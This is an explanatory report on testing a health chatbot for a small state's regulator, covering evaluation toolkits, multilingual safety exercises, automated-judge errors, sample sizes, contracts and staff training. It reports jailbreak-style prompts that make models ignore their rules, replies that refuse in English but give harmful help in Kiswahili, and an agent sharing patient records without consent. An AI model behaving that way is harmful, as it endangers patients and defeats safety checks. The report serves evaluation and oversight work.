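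Upkeep matters more, because language models and the ways of connecting to them change constantly. Inspect's long run of small releases is a good sign, although it also means testers should note the version they used and keep to it when comparing two chatbots. The AI Verify Foundation had tested Moonshot 0.4.10 only on Python 3.11, which dates from 2022. The latest change in Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*, a directory entry for the project, is from 11 December 2025. There may well be newer work that the entry doesn't show, so the regulator should check the project's own page before building anything on Moonshot.

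"Supports your language" can mean that the program displays the alphabet correctly, that the test questions are available in the language, or that the automatic scorer can accurately score replies written in it. Software usually displays the alphabet correctly. The regulator should ask for evidence that the scorer works in the language, since it will produce a percentage even if it can't process the replies correctly.

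Hardware is rarely an obstacle to using a tool that tests someone else's chatbot over the internet. But if the regulator wants to run a good scoring model itself, it will usually need to rent or buy GPUs. It may have to run the model itself if the test uses real patients' messages, because sending them to a scoring model abroad could break the country's data protection law, even with the names removed. Invented questions avoid this problem and are good enough for a first test.

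If countries accepted test results from abroad, vendors would not have to repeat the same test in 20 countries, and a small regulator's findings would carry more weight. There is no general system for this yet. The AI Verify Foundation and MLCommons signed a memorandum of intent in May 2024 to develop common benchmarks and seek global recognition for them, according to the foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*. The foundation also has an accreditation scheme for AI testers. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, a session facilitator compared the problem to electrical plugs, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries have different sockets, but travellers can still charge their phones because engineers developed adapters and common standards. Common standards are harder to develop for AI because engineers can measure voltage the same way everywhere, but there is no equally settled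 way to measure whether medical advice is safe.

The regulator can make its results easier for foreign agencies to check and accept by recording the software version, the scoring guide and every reply. But it shouldn't choose a test mainly because other agencies recognise it. It has to decide whether one chatbot is safe for its own patients, so the test's language and upkeep matter most. A tester who can code should probably start with Inspect, and one who can't should try Moonshot. The OECD's *From principles to practice* offers a fuller framework for matching tools to uses, which would be worth the effort for a larger agency with many systems to check.

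### Adapting a toolkit to local harms and law

Even a perfectly translated test question may not suit the place where a health chatbot will be used. Children's paracetamol syrup comes in different strengths in different countries, so "two teaspoons" may be right in one country and too much in another. Patients may combine tablets with a herbal remedy that no foreign test covers. "Go to the emergency department" is safe advice in a city but nearly useless on an island with one boat a day. If a family shares a phone, a chatbot that displays yesterday's question about pregnancy could put someone in danger even if its medical answers are correct.

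The best way to find such cases is to ask the people who already see things go wrong, such as pharmacists, nurses and the staff of a poisons line. The tester turns their stories into questions, and clinicians agree on the answers. She also has to change the scoring guide, because the new questions won't reveal much if any reply that recommends seeing a doctor still gets full marks.

Adapting a toolkit costs more than translating it. In Malawi, a team is trying to give communities a say over AI and data. According to an account of the fieldwork on the OECD's site, travel, translation and payments to participants go beyond normal AI development budgets. A donor who pays for "localisation" may be thinking only of translation.

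Legal categories need the same attention, because countries differ on which medicines require a prescription and on the age at which a patient can seek treatment without a parent. NIST's template includes a question about whether the organisation has documented the laws that apply to it, but NIST lists American references with the question, including an accountability framework for US federal agencies. The regulator can keep the question but should replace the references with its own country's medicines and data protection laws.

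Some content-safety tools make this kind of change easy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that it had tested with ROOST. The model classifies messages according to a written policy that the user supplies. A country can therefore use its own definition of dangerous medical claims, for example, without training a new model. A government could just as easily define criticism of the health minister as dangerous, though outsiders could notice this if it published the policy.

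### How toolkits fail

A toolkit can fail while its website still looks fine. One sign is that nobody can name the person or team who maintains it. LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI* page opens with a notice that the committee it describes no longer exists under that name, because its work moved to another group in February 2024. Many projects stop without such an orderly handover, and a country that has written one of these tools into its purchasing rules may find out only when a test won't run.

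Tests also go out of date. If a health ministry changes its malaria treatment guidelines, a chatbot that follows the new ones may fail a test based on the old ones. Inflated scores are harder to notice. Once questions have been online for a while, developers' training data may include them, and a chatbot can then score well from memory. If every system gets nearly full marks, the test may have become too easy or too familiar. Every question should show the date of its last review, and the regulator should keep some questions private.

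Donors like to report downloads, which are a poor measure of use. Automated systems download software packages repeatedly, and a student who tries a tool once counts as much as a regulator who relies on it. The 293 "stars" in Moonshot's directory entry are bookmarks, so they don't measure use either. Better measures are how many evaluations have been completed with the tool in the country and how many of those changed a decision. Either number may be zero, even for excellent software.

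The regulator can become dependent on one supplier if it uses a company's model to score replies. If the company withdraws that model, this year's scores are no longer comparable with last year's. If the same company also made the model being tested, the scorer may miss the same errors that model makes. The regulator can protect itself by keeping all the replies and a few hundred scores that clinicians gave by hand, and checking any new scorer against the clinicians' scores.

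The funding of the common tests raises a similar worry. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, is also a senior engineer at Google, according to Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone*. Ravindran defends the arrangement by comparing MLCommons to the industry bodies that set engineering standards. Companies do know a great deal about how their models fail, but, as with training from companies' own red teams, a regulator shouldn't rely on an industry test alone.

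### Common or locally made

The case for a common toolkit is strongest for the software. Two testers in a small state have no reason to write their own program for sending questions and storing replies, and theirs would probably have more bugs than Inspect. Common software also makes results easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute notes that organisations running evaluations often struggle with the lack of shared measurement standards. Two agencies can give the same chatbot different scores because they phrased the instructions differently.

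CPPR argues that shared benchmarks would also be "a real capacity gain" for a country like Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check a government AI system for fairness. They would be better than nothing, but a foreign benchmark can miss a local division, as the bias test that omits caste does in India. A good score could then make an official less likely to look for bias along that division.

Local tests don't have that problem, and they are getting easier to make. The Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, an open platform where communities can write their own evaluations of tools such as medical chatbots. A test that local clinicians wrote and kept private also has an advantage over a well-known one, because no developer has trained on it.

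Few people check local tests, so nobody may notice if a ministry that wants its free chatbot writes easy questions, or if a small team makes mistakes in the agreed answers. Neighbouring countries can help by reviewing each other's questions and sharing a small set that all of them use. If the chatbot does much better on one country's own questions than on the shared set, someone should check whether it is really safer there or the questions are too easy.

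The sensible combination for the small state is common software, a few dozen shared questions and a larger local set with its own scoring guide. Donors mostly offer the software, which is already free, so the regulator would do better to ask them to pay the clinicians who write the questions and revise them every year.

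## Testing an AI system in local languages

A chatbot that gives safe answers in English may give dangerous ones in another language, partly because it learned from less text in that language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but easily available data covers only about 1,500, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). Specialists call a language "low-resource" when it has little digital text or speech, even if millions of people speak it.

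Safety training adds to the gap. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good and bad replies, and Peppin and colleagues note that most of this work is in English or concentrates on harms common in Western data. The training may carry over only partly to other languages. Developers can fix much of this. When Cohere, where Peppin and colleagues work, trained its Aya 101 model to refuse in many languages, human experts found 78 to 89 percent fewer harmful replies to hostile prompts.

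An English safety test translated into a local language can miss problems. A translator can accidentally make a dangerous request harmless or meaningless, so the model passes the test easily. Even a perfect translation can leave out local dangers. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West.

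Testers still can't systematically check the safety of AI systems in most low-resource languages, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a joint article from South Korea's AI safety institute and the UN Development Programme. A model's answer reveals little about its safeguards unless the model understood the question. The regulator could therefore start with 20 easy questions. If the health chatbot can't explain in the local language how to take a child's temperature, the ministry can refuse it without further testing.

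Song and colleagues also report that using AI in these languages can cost up to five times as much as using it in English. At that price, the 900 replies in the earlier test would cost $22.50 instead of $4.50. The regulator can afford that, but the ministry would pay the higher rate for every patient's question once the free year ended.

Newer systems still do worse outside English. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) describes a December 2026 test of six AI agents that hold spoken conversations, using 213 business scenarios in nine languages. Accuracy was on average 17 points lower than in English, according to a summary in Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026). It fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and 6 in German. The test measured performance, not safety, but it gives a reason not to guess how well a system will work in a language from the amount of text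 available in it, since Japanese and Korean have far more text than most languages.

### The joint multilingual exercise

The international network of AI safety institutes has tested the safety of language models in different languages. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The main report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), names Singapore as the leader, while the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders too. Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also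 took part.

The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams used both people and machines to translate more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the results. For some languages, the teams used only part of the set, such as 248 prompts for Farsi.

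Singapore's team used Moonshot to run the prompts in all ten languages. A third AI model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers answered the same questions, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

On average, the reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B and don't reveal which is which. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 percent of English. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to make the model ignore its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's replies to these attempts were acceptable. Safeguards were strongest on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, English scored about 8 percent below the best other language for Model A and 14 percent below for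 Model B.

The averages don't show that one model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, or that some Telugu replies counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant. The Canadian team that reviewed the Telugu replies remarked that the safest response to most of the prompts would have been to say that the model didn't understand the language, but the models rarely did so. The scoring guide for a health chatbot needs a separate mark for useless replies, because a patient who asks about an overdose and gets nonsense is still in danger.

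Kenya's team reviewed the Kiswahili replies. The models sometimes mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In some cases a model clearly refused in English but gave part of the harmful help in Kiswahili before refusing. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in one category, so a ministry can't assume that one model's results in Kiswahili apply to another.

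Translation also caused problems. In one prompt about someone's handwriting, "forge" was translated into the Malay word for "copy", which made the request much milder. Another prompt asked for a copyrighted poem by T.S. Eliot, but the Cantonese reviewer applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. This made the request legal, so the prompt no longer worked as a test.

### Where the automated judge went wrong

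The automated judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on no more than 5 percent. These rates seem to combine disagreements about whether a reply was harmful with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, for instance, the judge and the reviewers agreed in 97 percent of cases on whether a reply was acceptable.

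The Japanese results show why the kind of disagreement matters. On one set of 400 replies from each model, the reviewers found 81 of the first model's replies and 30 of the second's unacceptable. The judge passed 40 of those 81 and 19 of those 30, but never rejected a reply that the reviewers had accepted. Using the judge alone would have given the first model a failure rate of about 10 percent, compared with the reviewers' 20 percent.

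The judge's most common error was to mark a reply as safe when it opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. It also missed bad advice in replies that looked responsible. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the English reply recommended avoiding contact and reporting the gun-making, but the Farsi reply recommended talking to the neighbour, and the judge accepted it. In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes marked safe replies as unsafe.

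The human verdicts are not perfect either. One person reviewed all the Telugu replies, and another reviewed all the Farsi ones. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict while they worked, which probably made them agree with it more often. Most results come from a single run, and the testing took place before February 2025. The scores are therefore of little use for choosing a model now, but the design is still worth copying.

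### The later round on AI agents

The network's next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a file search to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This time there were two automated judges, and the reviewers did not see the automated verdicts while they worked.

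| | Chat models | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, including English | 10 | 9 |
| Size of test in each language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of replies or tasks that passed | 85.1% and 73.7% for the two models | About 46% and 23% for the two models |
| Disagreement between automated judges and people | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |
| Kiswahili | Models up to 31 points apart in one category | 50.6% and 19.9% passed; judges disagreed with people on 39.6% |

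The models and tasks differed, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. An agent could also fail through lack of skill, because a pass meant either refusing a harmful task or completing a harmless one safely. Seah and colleagues still think agents are probably harder to make safe, and this seems right. Results were slightly better in English overall, but the difference disappeared in some of the more detailed comparisons.

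In Kiswahili, the better of the two models sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who had asked for them or whether the patients had agreed. If the vendor later offers a version of the chatbot that can book appointments and open files, the regulator will need to test it again from the beginning.

### How many questions a test needs

A test needs enough questions to tell a real difference from chance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance, recommends weighing the number of questions against the budget. A calculation called power analysis estimates how many questions are needed.

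Suppose 10 percent of the chatbot's replies to a set of difficult questions are harmful in English, and the testers want to be able to detect a rise to 15 percent in the local language. The number of prompts they need in each language is:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

- 0.10 × 0.90 is the share of harmful replies in English multiplied by the share of safe ones, and 0.15 × 0.85 is the same for the local language. They measure how much luck affects each result. Luck matters most when half the replies are harmful and least when nearly all are safe.
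- 0.05 is the gap that the testers want to detect, 15 percent minus 10 percent. Because the formula squares it, small gaps are expensive. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes about 200 prompts per language, but a rise from 10 to 12.5 percent takes about 2,500.
- 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 stands for 5 percent significance, which means that if the two languages were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 stands for 80 percent power, which means that if the gap really is five points, the test will detect it four times out of five.

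If two reviewers read every reply in both languages, they make 680 × 2 × 2 = 2,720 judgements. At three minutes each, that takes 136 hours, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. The second reviewer makes the verdicts more reliable but doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. Asking the same question three times doesn't count as asking three questions, because the chatbot will tend to make the same mistake each time. By this formula, the earlier test with 300 questions could reliably detect a rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent, but not a rise to 15 percent.

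The sum is smaller if the local prompts are translations of the English ones. The testers can then compare the two replies to each prompt, and only the pairs with different verdicts help to show which language is safer. The formula becomes:

n = 7.84 × (share of pairs with different verdicts − 0.05²) / 0.05²

If harmful replies in the two languages were unrelated, the verdicts would differ for 22 percent of pairs and the test would again need about 680 prompts. Usually, though, a prompt that gets a harmful reply in one language also gets one in the other. If 8 percent of prompts get a harmful reply only in the local language and 3 percent only in English, the verdicts differ for 11 percent of pairs. About 340 prompts are then enough, and reviewing the replies takes 68 hours.

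A saving of that size is realistic. Seah and colleagues report 239 pairs of English and Korean results from the agent tests. The agent passed in both languages in 62 pairs, failed in both in 118, passed only in English in 50, and passed only in Korean in 9. The results therefore differed in 25 percent of pairs, compared with about 49 percent expected if results in the two languages were unrelated.

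Pairing doesn't help with questions that exist only in the local language, so the regulator should leave those out of the comparison with English.

An automated judge would save most of the reviewers' time, but it could reverse the result. If it caught every harmful reply in English but only about half of those in the local language, as happened with the first model in Japanese, the local language would look safer than English. True rates of 10 percent in English and 15 percent in the local language would appear as 10 and 7.6 percent. This is why NAAIMES recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For the ministry, that sample has to include replies in the local language.

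### What a ministry can do with the result

The ministry should decide what it will do with each possible result before the test begins. Otherwise an official who wants the free chatbot can decide afterwards that 15 percent is acceptable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's institute that testers with few resources should be clear about what decision their work will inform and what results would change it.

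| Action | When it makes sense | What the contract has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Dangerous replies are common, or the chatbot barely understands the language | Leaving before launch, or cancelling without a penalty |
| Restrict | The failures are mostly in one topic or one language | Blocking topics or sending them to a nurse |
| Demand a fix | The vendor can repair the fault and wants the contract | A deadline, a second test, and no payment until the chatbot passes |
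| Share the finding | Other agencies or countries use the same system | Publishing the results without the vendor's permission |

If 15 percent of a chatbot's answers to 680 test prompts are harmful, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Testers choose difficult questions on purpose, so this rate doesn't estimate the share of patients who would get dangerous advice. Comparing the results with English helps in an argument with the vendor, who can't easily claim that the questions were too hard if the chatbot answered the same ones safely in English. But a patient who doesn't read English needs to know whether the chatbot is safer than the advice available now. In a village without a clinic, that advice may come from a neighbour who is guessing or from a general chatbot that nobody has tested in the local language.

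This is a reason to try restricting the chatbot before refusing it outright, if the failures allow it. For example, it could answer questions about opening hours and vaccination dates and pass every question about doses to a nurse. Limiting it to English would be simpler but would exclude most of the patients it was meant for.

If the ministry demands a fix, the regulator should give the vendor enough examples to find the fault but keep the other questions private for the second test. Cohere's results with Aya suggest that it is reasonable to ask for better safeguards in a particular language, though a vendor that builds on another company's model may have to pass the request on to that company.

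Sharing is the cheapest of the four actions and could help the most people. A fault in a chatbot's Kiswahili, for example, could matter to health ministries from Kenya to the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends that testers be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details that would help someone misuse a system or contaminate future tests. The ministry could publish its failure rates and scoring guide, and share the test questions confidentially with neighbouring regulators.

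### Access and contract terms

None of this works if the vendor can stop the test. Bhatia and colleagues write that AI companies' current policies don't encourage or enable independent evaluation, and that some companies' access schemes let them choose their own evaluators. Key companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A small state's medicines regulator is unlikely to be high on their list, so the ministry should write the access it needs into the contract:

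- permission to send several thousand automated questions before launch and after every change of model
- notice before the model or the vendor's instructions to it change
- a list of the languages in which the vendor has tested safety, with the results
- the right to publish findings and to suspend the service at once

The list of supported languages matters because, as Peppin and colleagues point out, developers often don't provide one. One of the two models in the joint exercise officially supported only English, although it could produce text in the other languages. If a vendor won't name the local language in the contract, that is a useful warning to the ministry that the system may not work well in it.

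Public promises can help in these negotiations. The New Delhi company commitment on tests in neglected languages isn't binding. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 60 organisations announced a five-year goal in September 2026 of safe and effective AI services in the languages of an estimated 3.4 billion people. That goal presumably isn't binding either. But if a vendor has signed one of them, the ministry can ask it to make the same promise in the contract, with the language and a date, and the vendor would find a refusal awkward to explain.

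The regulator also needs to be able to run the test itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the models. Kenya moved from reviewing replies to writing new fraud tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. The Kenyan researchers influenced what the network tested, but it isn't clear that they could have repeated the test alone.

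Adan and colleagues also found that African teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access never became more than partly independent. Teams commonly depend on free credits from a technology company, which can withdraw them, so they have a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the company. The health regulator should avoid this problem by paying for its own tests, since several thousand questions to the chatbot would cost perhaps $100 even at the higher price for a low-resource language.

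The ministry should ask for all these terms before the free year begins, while it still has bargaining power and no patients depend on the chatbot.

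## Designing training that produces working staff

Good contract terms achieve little if nobody at the regulator can send the questions and judge the replies. The small state's medicines regulator has two testing posts to fill, and donors will readily offer it courses. Most donors will report how many people attended, since they know that number on the last day. But the regulator needs someone in one of those posts to have finished an evaluation a year after the course, and an official to have acted on it.

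### The main formats

Open online courses are the cheapest format. The learning platform Apolitical received $5 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to train a million public servants in two years, according to the news site Nordot, which works out to $5 each. ITU runs a larger effort, the AI Skills Coalition, with courses ranging from school-level AI literacy to graduate study. When the coalition launched in January 2025, ITU aimed to train 10,000 people by the end of the year. ITU's *AI Skills Coalition* reported 20,000 learners after one year, and ITU's *Discover our impact* now gives a 2026 figure of more than 36 million.

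Teaching is very unlikely to have grown 1,800-fold in a year. The new figure counts people "reached" through activities "linked" to the Coalition, which had meanwhile arranged to put courses on a platform with more than 160 million users. Neither figure measures how many people finished a course.

Short seminars reach far fewer people but let them ask questions. Singapore's foreign ministry pays for a five-day course on AI for officials from developing countries. IPOS International's *Transforming Public Service with the Power of Artificial Intelligence* describes two runs in 2024, one for 15 officials from the Palestinian Authority and one for 29 officials from 27 countries. The mixed group probably had better conversations, but nearly everyone in it went home as the only person in the office who had taken the course, whereas the 15 Palestinian officials could continue working together.

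University degrees teach in more depth and can continue after a donor leaves. But they are hard to start because many universities in poorer countries lack the computing power, up-to-date curricula and specialist teachers, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* lists two planned honours courses on AI safety, along with workshops on red-teaming. A small state could start with less, for example by adding a module on AI testing to an existing statistics degree.

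Research fellowships pay people to work on one problem with a mentor. A fellowship in Cape Town on how AI systems cooperate costs about $20,500 per person, including a stipend that makes up 46 percent of the total, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The work can be directly useful. One fellow, Omer Abead, presented a way to test whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The agent that gave away patient records in the Kiswahili tests failed to make this judgment.

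Supervised work on a real evaluation is the slowest format to expand, because an experienced tester can guide only a few people at once, but it is the only one in which the trainee does the whole job. A trainee can learn in a lecture that scoring guides need to be clear, but she will remember it better after two clinicians have disagreed about how to score 40 of the replies in her evaluation. The Kenyan researchers who moved from reviewing replies to writing fraud tasks learned partly this way.

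The table compares the formats. The costs of seminars and supervised work are rough estimates.

| Format | Length | Cost per person | Usual intake | What a graduate could do for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open online course | Hours | About $5 | Thousands or more | Notice that a fluent answer may be wrong |
| Short seminar | Two days to two weeks | A few thousand dollars, mostly travel | 15–30 | Ask a vendor better questions |
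| University degree | A year or more | Fees and living costs | One class | Choose a sample size and defend it |
| Research fellowship | Three months or more | About $20,000 | 6–15 | Design a new test |
| Supervised evaluation | Two to six months | $15,000–30,000, mostly the supervisor's time | One or two per supervisor | Run the next test alone |

A donor with $20,500 can pay for one fellow in Cape Town or 4,100 online learners. The higher number looks better in an annual report, even if none of those learners could test a chatbot.

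### How much of each course concerns safety

Course titles are a poor guide to content. In early 2026, APCICT, the UN's training centre for Asia and the Pacific, ran two courses with almost the same name. APCICT's *AI Essential for Policymakers and Civil Servants* (2026) describes a two-day course in Yerevan on governance frameworks, readiness and risk. APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants* describes a three-day course in Manila, requested by the Philippine Senate, that combined trustworthy AI with practice in writing prompts, which could have taken up much of the course.

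Timetables tell you more. The ILINA Program, which is based in Nairobi and looks for African researchers to work on large, neglected problems, has published a full one. The 2025 seminar, which Abungu sets out in *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, had 12 weekly classes:

- two on computers, coding and the basics of AI
- seven on safety governance, including catastrophic risk, company policies, control of computing power, and liability
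- three on how to do and publish research

A very high share of the classes, 58 percent, concerned safety, and none taught people to use AI at work. But only one class covered audits and evaluations, and its materials were readings on how such tests work and where they fall short. Abungu also tells participants that the course will refer mostly to the United States and the EU. A graduate would understand why a vendor's safety claims might be weak, but would still need to learn how to run the health chatbot test. That is reasonable for a seminar meant to train governance researchers. ILINA's research fellowship has since come closer to meeting the regulator's needs by inviting projects that turn test results into policy advice for African countries.

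AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, also focuses on safety and governance. It began its civil service training with a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. Its separate session for members of parliament included a hands-on "jailbreaking" exercise, in which participants use prompts to try to get a model to break its own rules. Half an hour of this probably does more than a lecture to persuade a politician that safeguards can fail, especially if the jailbreak works in the politician's own language.

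Most government courses teach officials to use AI. Singapore's focuses on policymaking and public services. The Development Academy of the Philippines' *DAP Pilots AI Training Program to Boost Public Service Delivery* describes five days of training in June 2025 on using AI for efficiency and innovation. Twentytwo13's *Malaysian govt upskills 200 ‘Change Ambassadors’ in Gen AI tools* reports that Malaysia trained 200 civil servants in a week to pass on their knowledge of AI tools, and that one of them, Chor Yee Reen, realised AI could save her time on minutes and reports. These skills are reasonable to teach, but they add little to a country's ability to refuse a bad AI system.

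| Programme | Length and intake | Safety and governance | General AI use | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU's AI Skills Coalition | 247 courses of all lengths; open to anyone | Some courses, for example on governance and human rights | Much of the catalogue | 36 million "reached" |
| AI Safety Asia's fellowship | 12 weeks; junior researchers and officials | The whole course | None advertised | More than 2,000 people "engaged" across all its work |
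| ILINA's 2025 seminar | 12 weekly classes; undergraduates and graduates | 7 of 12 classes | None | Names of fellowships that alumni joined |
| Singapore's course | Five days; 15 and 29 officials in 2024 | A minor part, judging by its description | Most of the course | Attendance |

The reskilling principles and workforce playbook from the New Delhi summit look more like the government courses. According to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, both are meant to help prepare for "a future AI driven economy". That is a labour-market goal, and the passage doesn't mention testing, evaluation or safety. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the principles among the summit's results but not the playbook. A course based on these documents might be very useful to a clerk whose job is changing, but a government should count it as safety training only if the timetable includes testing.

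Singapore could easily add such practice time to its own course. UNDP's *Responsible AI* (2025) says that Singapore's government technology agency has built Litmus, a service that tests chatbots for unreliable, biased or unsafe answers before public agencies launch them, and plans to share it with other countries. Each official could spend two of the course's five days using Litmus to test a chatbot from their own country.

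### Whether training changes anyone's work

*Using Training to Build Capacity for Development*, published in 2008 by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, is the best-known study of this question, though it does not cover AI. It examined courses that the Bank had paid for within its projects and courses run by the Bank's own training institute. Most participants learned something, but the training made their organisations better able to do their work only about half the time. Courses did better when they met a need the organisation had identified and when participants got support to use what they had learned back at work. The study is old, and AI changes faster than most subjects the Bank taught, but trainees in any subject face the same problem when they return to an office with no budget, data or authority.

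Large online courses lose most people much earlier. Katy Jordan's 2015 review of 221 open online courses found a median completion rate of 12.6 percent, ranging from below 1 percent to about 52 percent. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente later analysed 12.7 million registrations for courses from Harvard and MIT. In the 2017–18 academic year, about 3 percent of registrants finished, compared with 46 percent of those who had paid for a certificate. Some people register only to watch one lecture, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that a course is bad, but it does raise the cost per person trained. If a million public servants registered for a course at $5 each and 3 percent finished, each completion would cost about $167.

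Employers can raise course completion rates. Mission Karmayogi, India's online training system for government officials, had more than 15 million users and 70 million completed courses by January 2026, according to the Capacity Building Commission (2026), which runs it. That is nearly five courses per user, presumably because learning is part of the job. The courses cover far more than AI, and some may be very short.

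AI programmes have published little about what their graduates did afterwards. IAPS, an American think tank, published the most complete follow-up, giving the next step of each of the 12 people in its three-month policy fellowship in 2024. Reporting on everyone matters because a programme can always find a few successes. *Alumni outcomes*, from the British fellowship programme ERA, presents testimonials from 12 of more than 200 fellows. ILINA's funding application on Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, describes "a creditable record" of helping people join leading organisations but gives no numbers.

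Even the IAPS follow-up can't show how much the fellowship contributed. One of the 12 was a Princeton doctoral student with more than ten years' experience as a US government analyst, who would probably have done well anyway. A programme could cheaply get a better estimate of its effect by also asking applicants who narrowly missed a place what they are doing now.

Mass programmes mostly rely on learners' self-reports. The AI Opportunity Fund's *End-Beneficiary Workers (EBWs) Post-Survey*, for an Asia-Pacific training scheme, asks workers about their experience of the course and changes in their awareness and use of AI. The survey takes 20 minutes, and workers who enjoyed the course are more likely to complete it. None of the programmes in the table above has published how many of its trainees hold a testing job a year later, or how many have completed an evaluation.

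### What 5,000 places might leave behind

China's five-year pledge of 5,000 training places, which THISDAY's *China Offers 5,000 AI Training Slots to Developing Countries* (2026) also reports, comes to about 7.5 a year for each of 134 developing countries. The number of working staff who result depends on three rates:

staff who remain = places × share who finish × share who enter a relevant post × share who stay two years

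Suppose 80 percent of trainees finish, half of those enter a relevant post, and 70 percent of those who enter stay for two years. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for a programme like this.

7.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 2.1

If every place teaches something relevant to testing, each year's places would leave the country with about two testers, and the whole five-year pledge with about ten. Ten would be a superb result for a small state. If only one place in five is relevant, the country would get about two testers from all five years.

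The same calculation shows where extra effort would help most. The last column of the table uses an assumed cost of $20,500 for every place, as in Cape Town, whether or not the trainee finishes.

| Change to the illustrative rates | Staff who remain from one year's places | Cost per person who remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | $73,000 |
| Everyone finishes | 2.6 | $59,000 |
| 90 percent stay two years | 2.7 | $57,000 |
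| 90 percent enter a relevant post | 3.8 | $41,000 |

Course organisers spend most of their effort on the course, and perhaps on getting people to finish it. At the rates assumed here, making sure that trainees have a job to go to would produce more working staff than perfect attendance would. If nearly all trainees already had testing jobs, keeping them would matter more. But in countries with few such jobs, the assumption that half of trainees have one is probably generous.

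### Starting from the post

The regulator should therefore create the post before it chooses the trainee. The finance ministry has to approve a salary and a job description that names testing as the main duty, which can take longer than the course. A donor can help by holding the trainee's place on the course until the post exists. A donor that has to spend its budget by December will dislike the delay, but a place given to somebody with no post is likely to be wasted.

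The employer should help choose the trainee. Applicants to Singapore's course need a nomination from their government, according to the Singapore Cooperation Programme's *Transforming Public Service with the Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This is a good rule, but a ministry can still nominate someone because they are available or as a reward. A stronger rule would require the trainee's manager to sign a statement naming the system the trainee will test after the course. The Singapore course is for mid- and senior-level officials, who rarely run tests themselves but decide what happens to the findings. It therefore makes sense to send testers on a technical course and their directors on a short seminar.

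Training should use the country's own cases. An ITU Academy course for civil servants in Bhutan linked AI to national development goals and had groups define a problem, work out a solution and present it. Participants needed an overall grade of 70 percent for a certificate. The method is good, but it produces plans for using AI. With little change, the groups could instead test a chatbot that a ministry already uses and present the worst answers they found. This would also produce the first 50 questions of a local test set, which the regulator needs anyway.

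The formats also work better in sequence than alone. For one tester at the medicines regulator, a year might look like this:

| When | Training | What she produces |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before | Online statistics and coding, during working hours | A short program that reads a spreadsheet |
| Week 1 | Seminar with a visiting tester and local clinicians | 50 draft questions for the chatbot |
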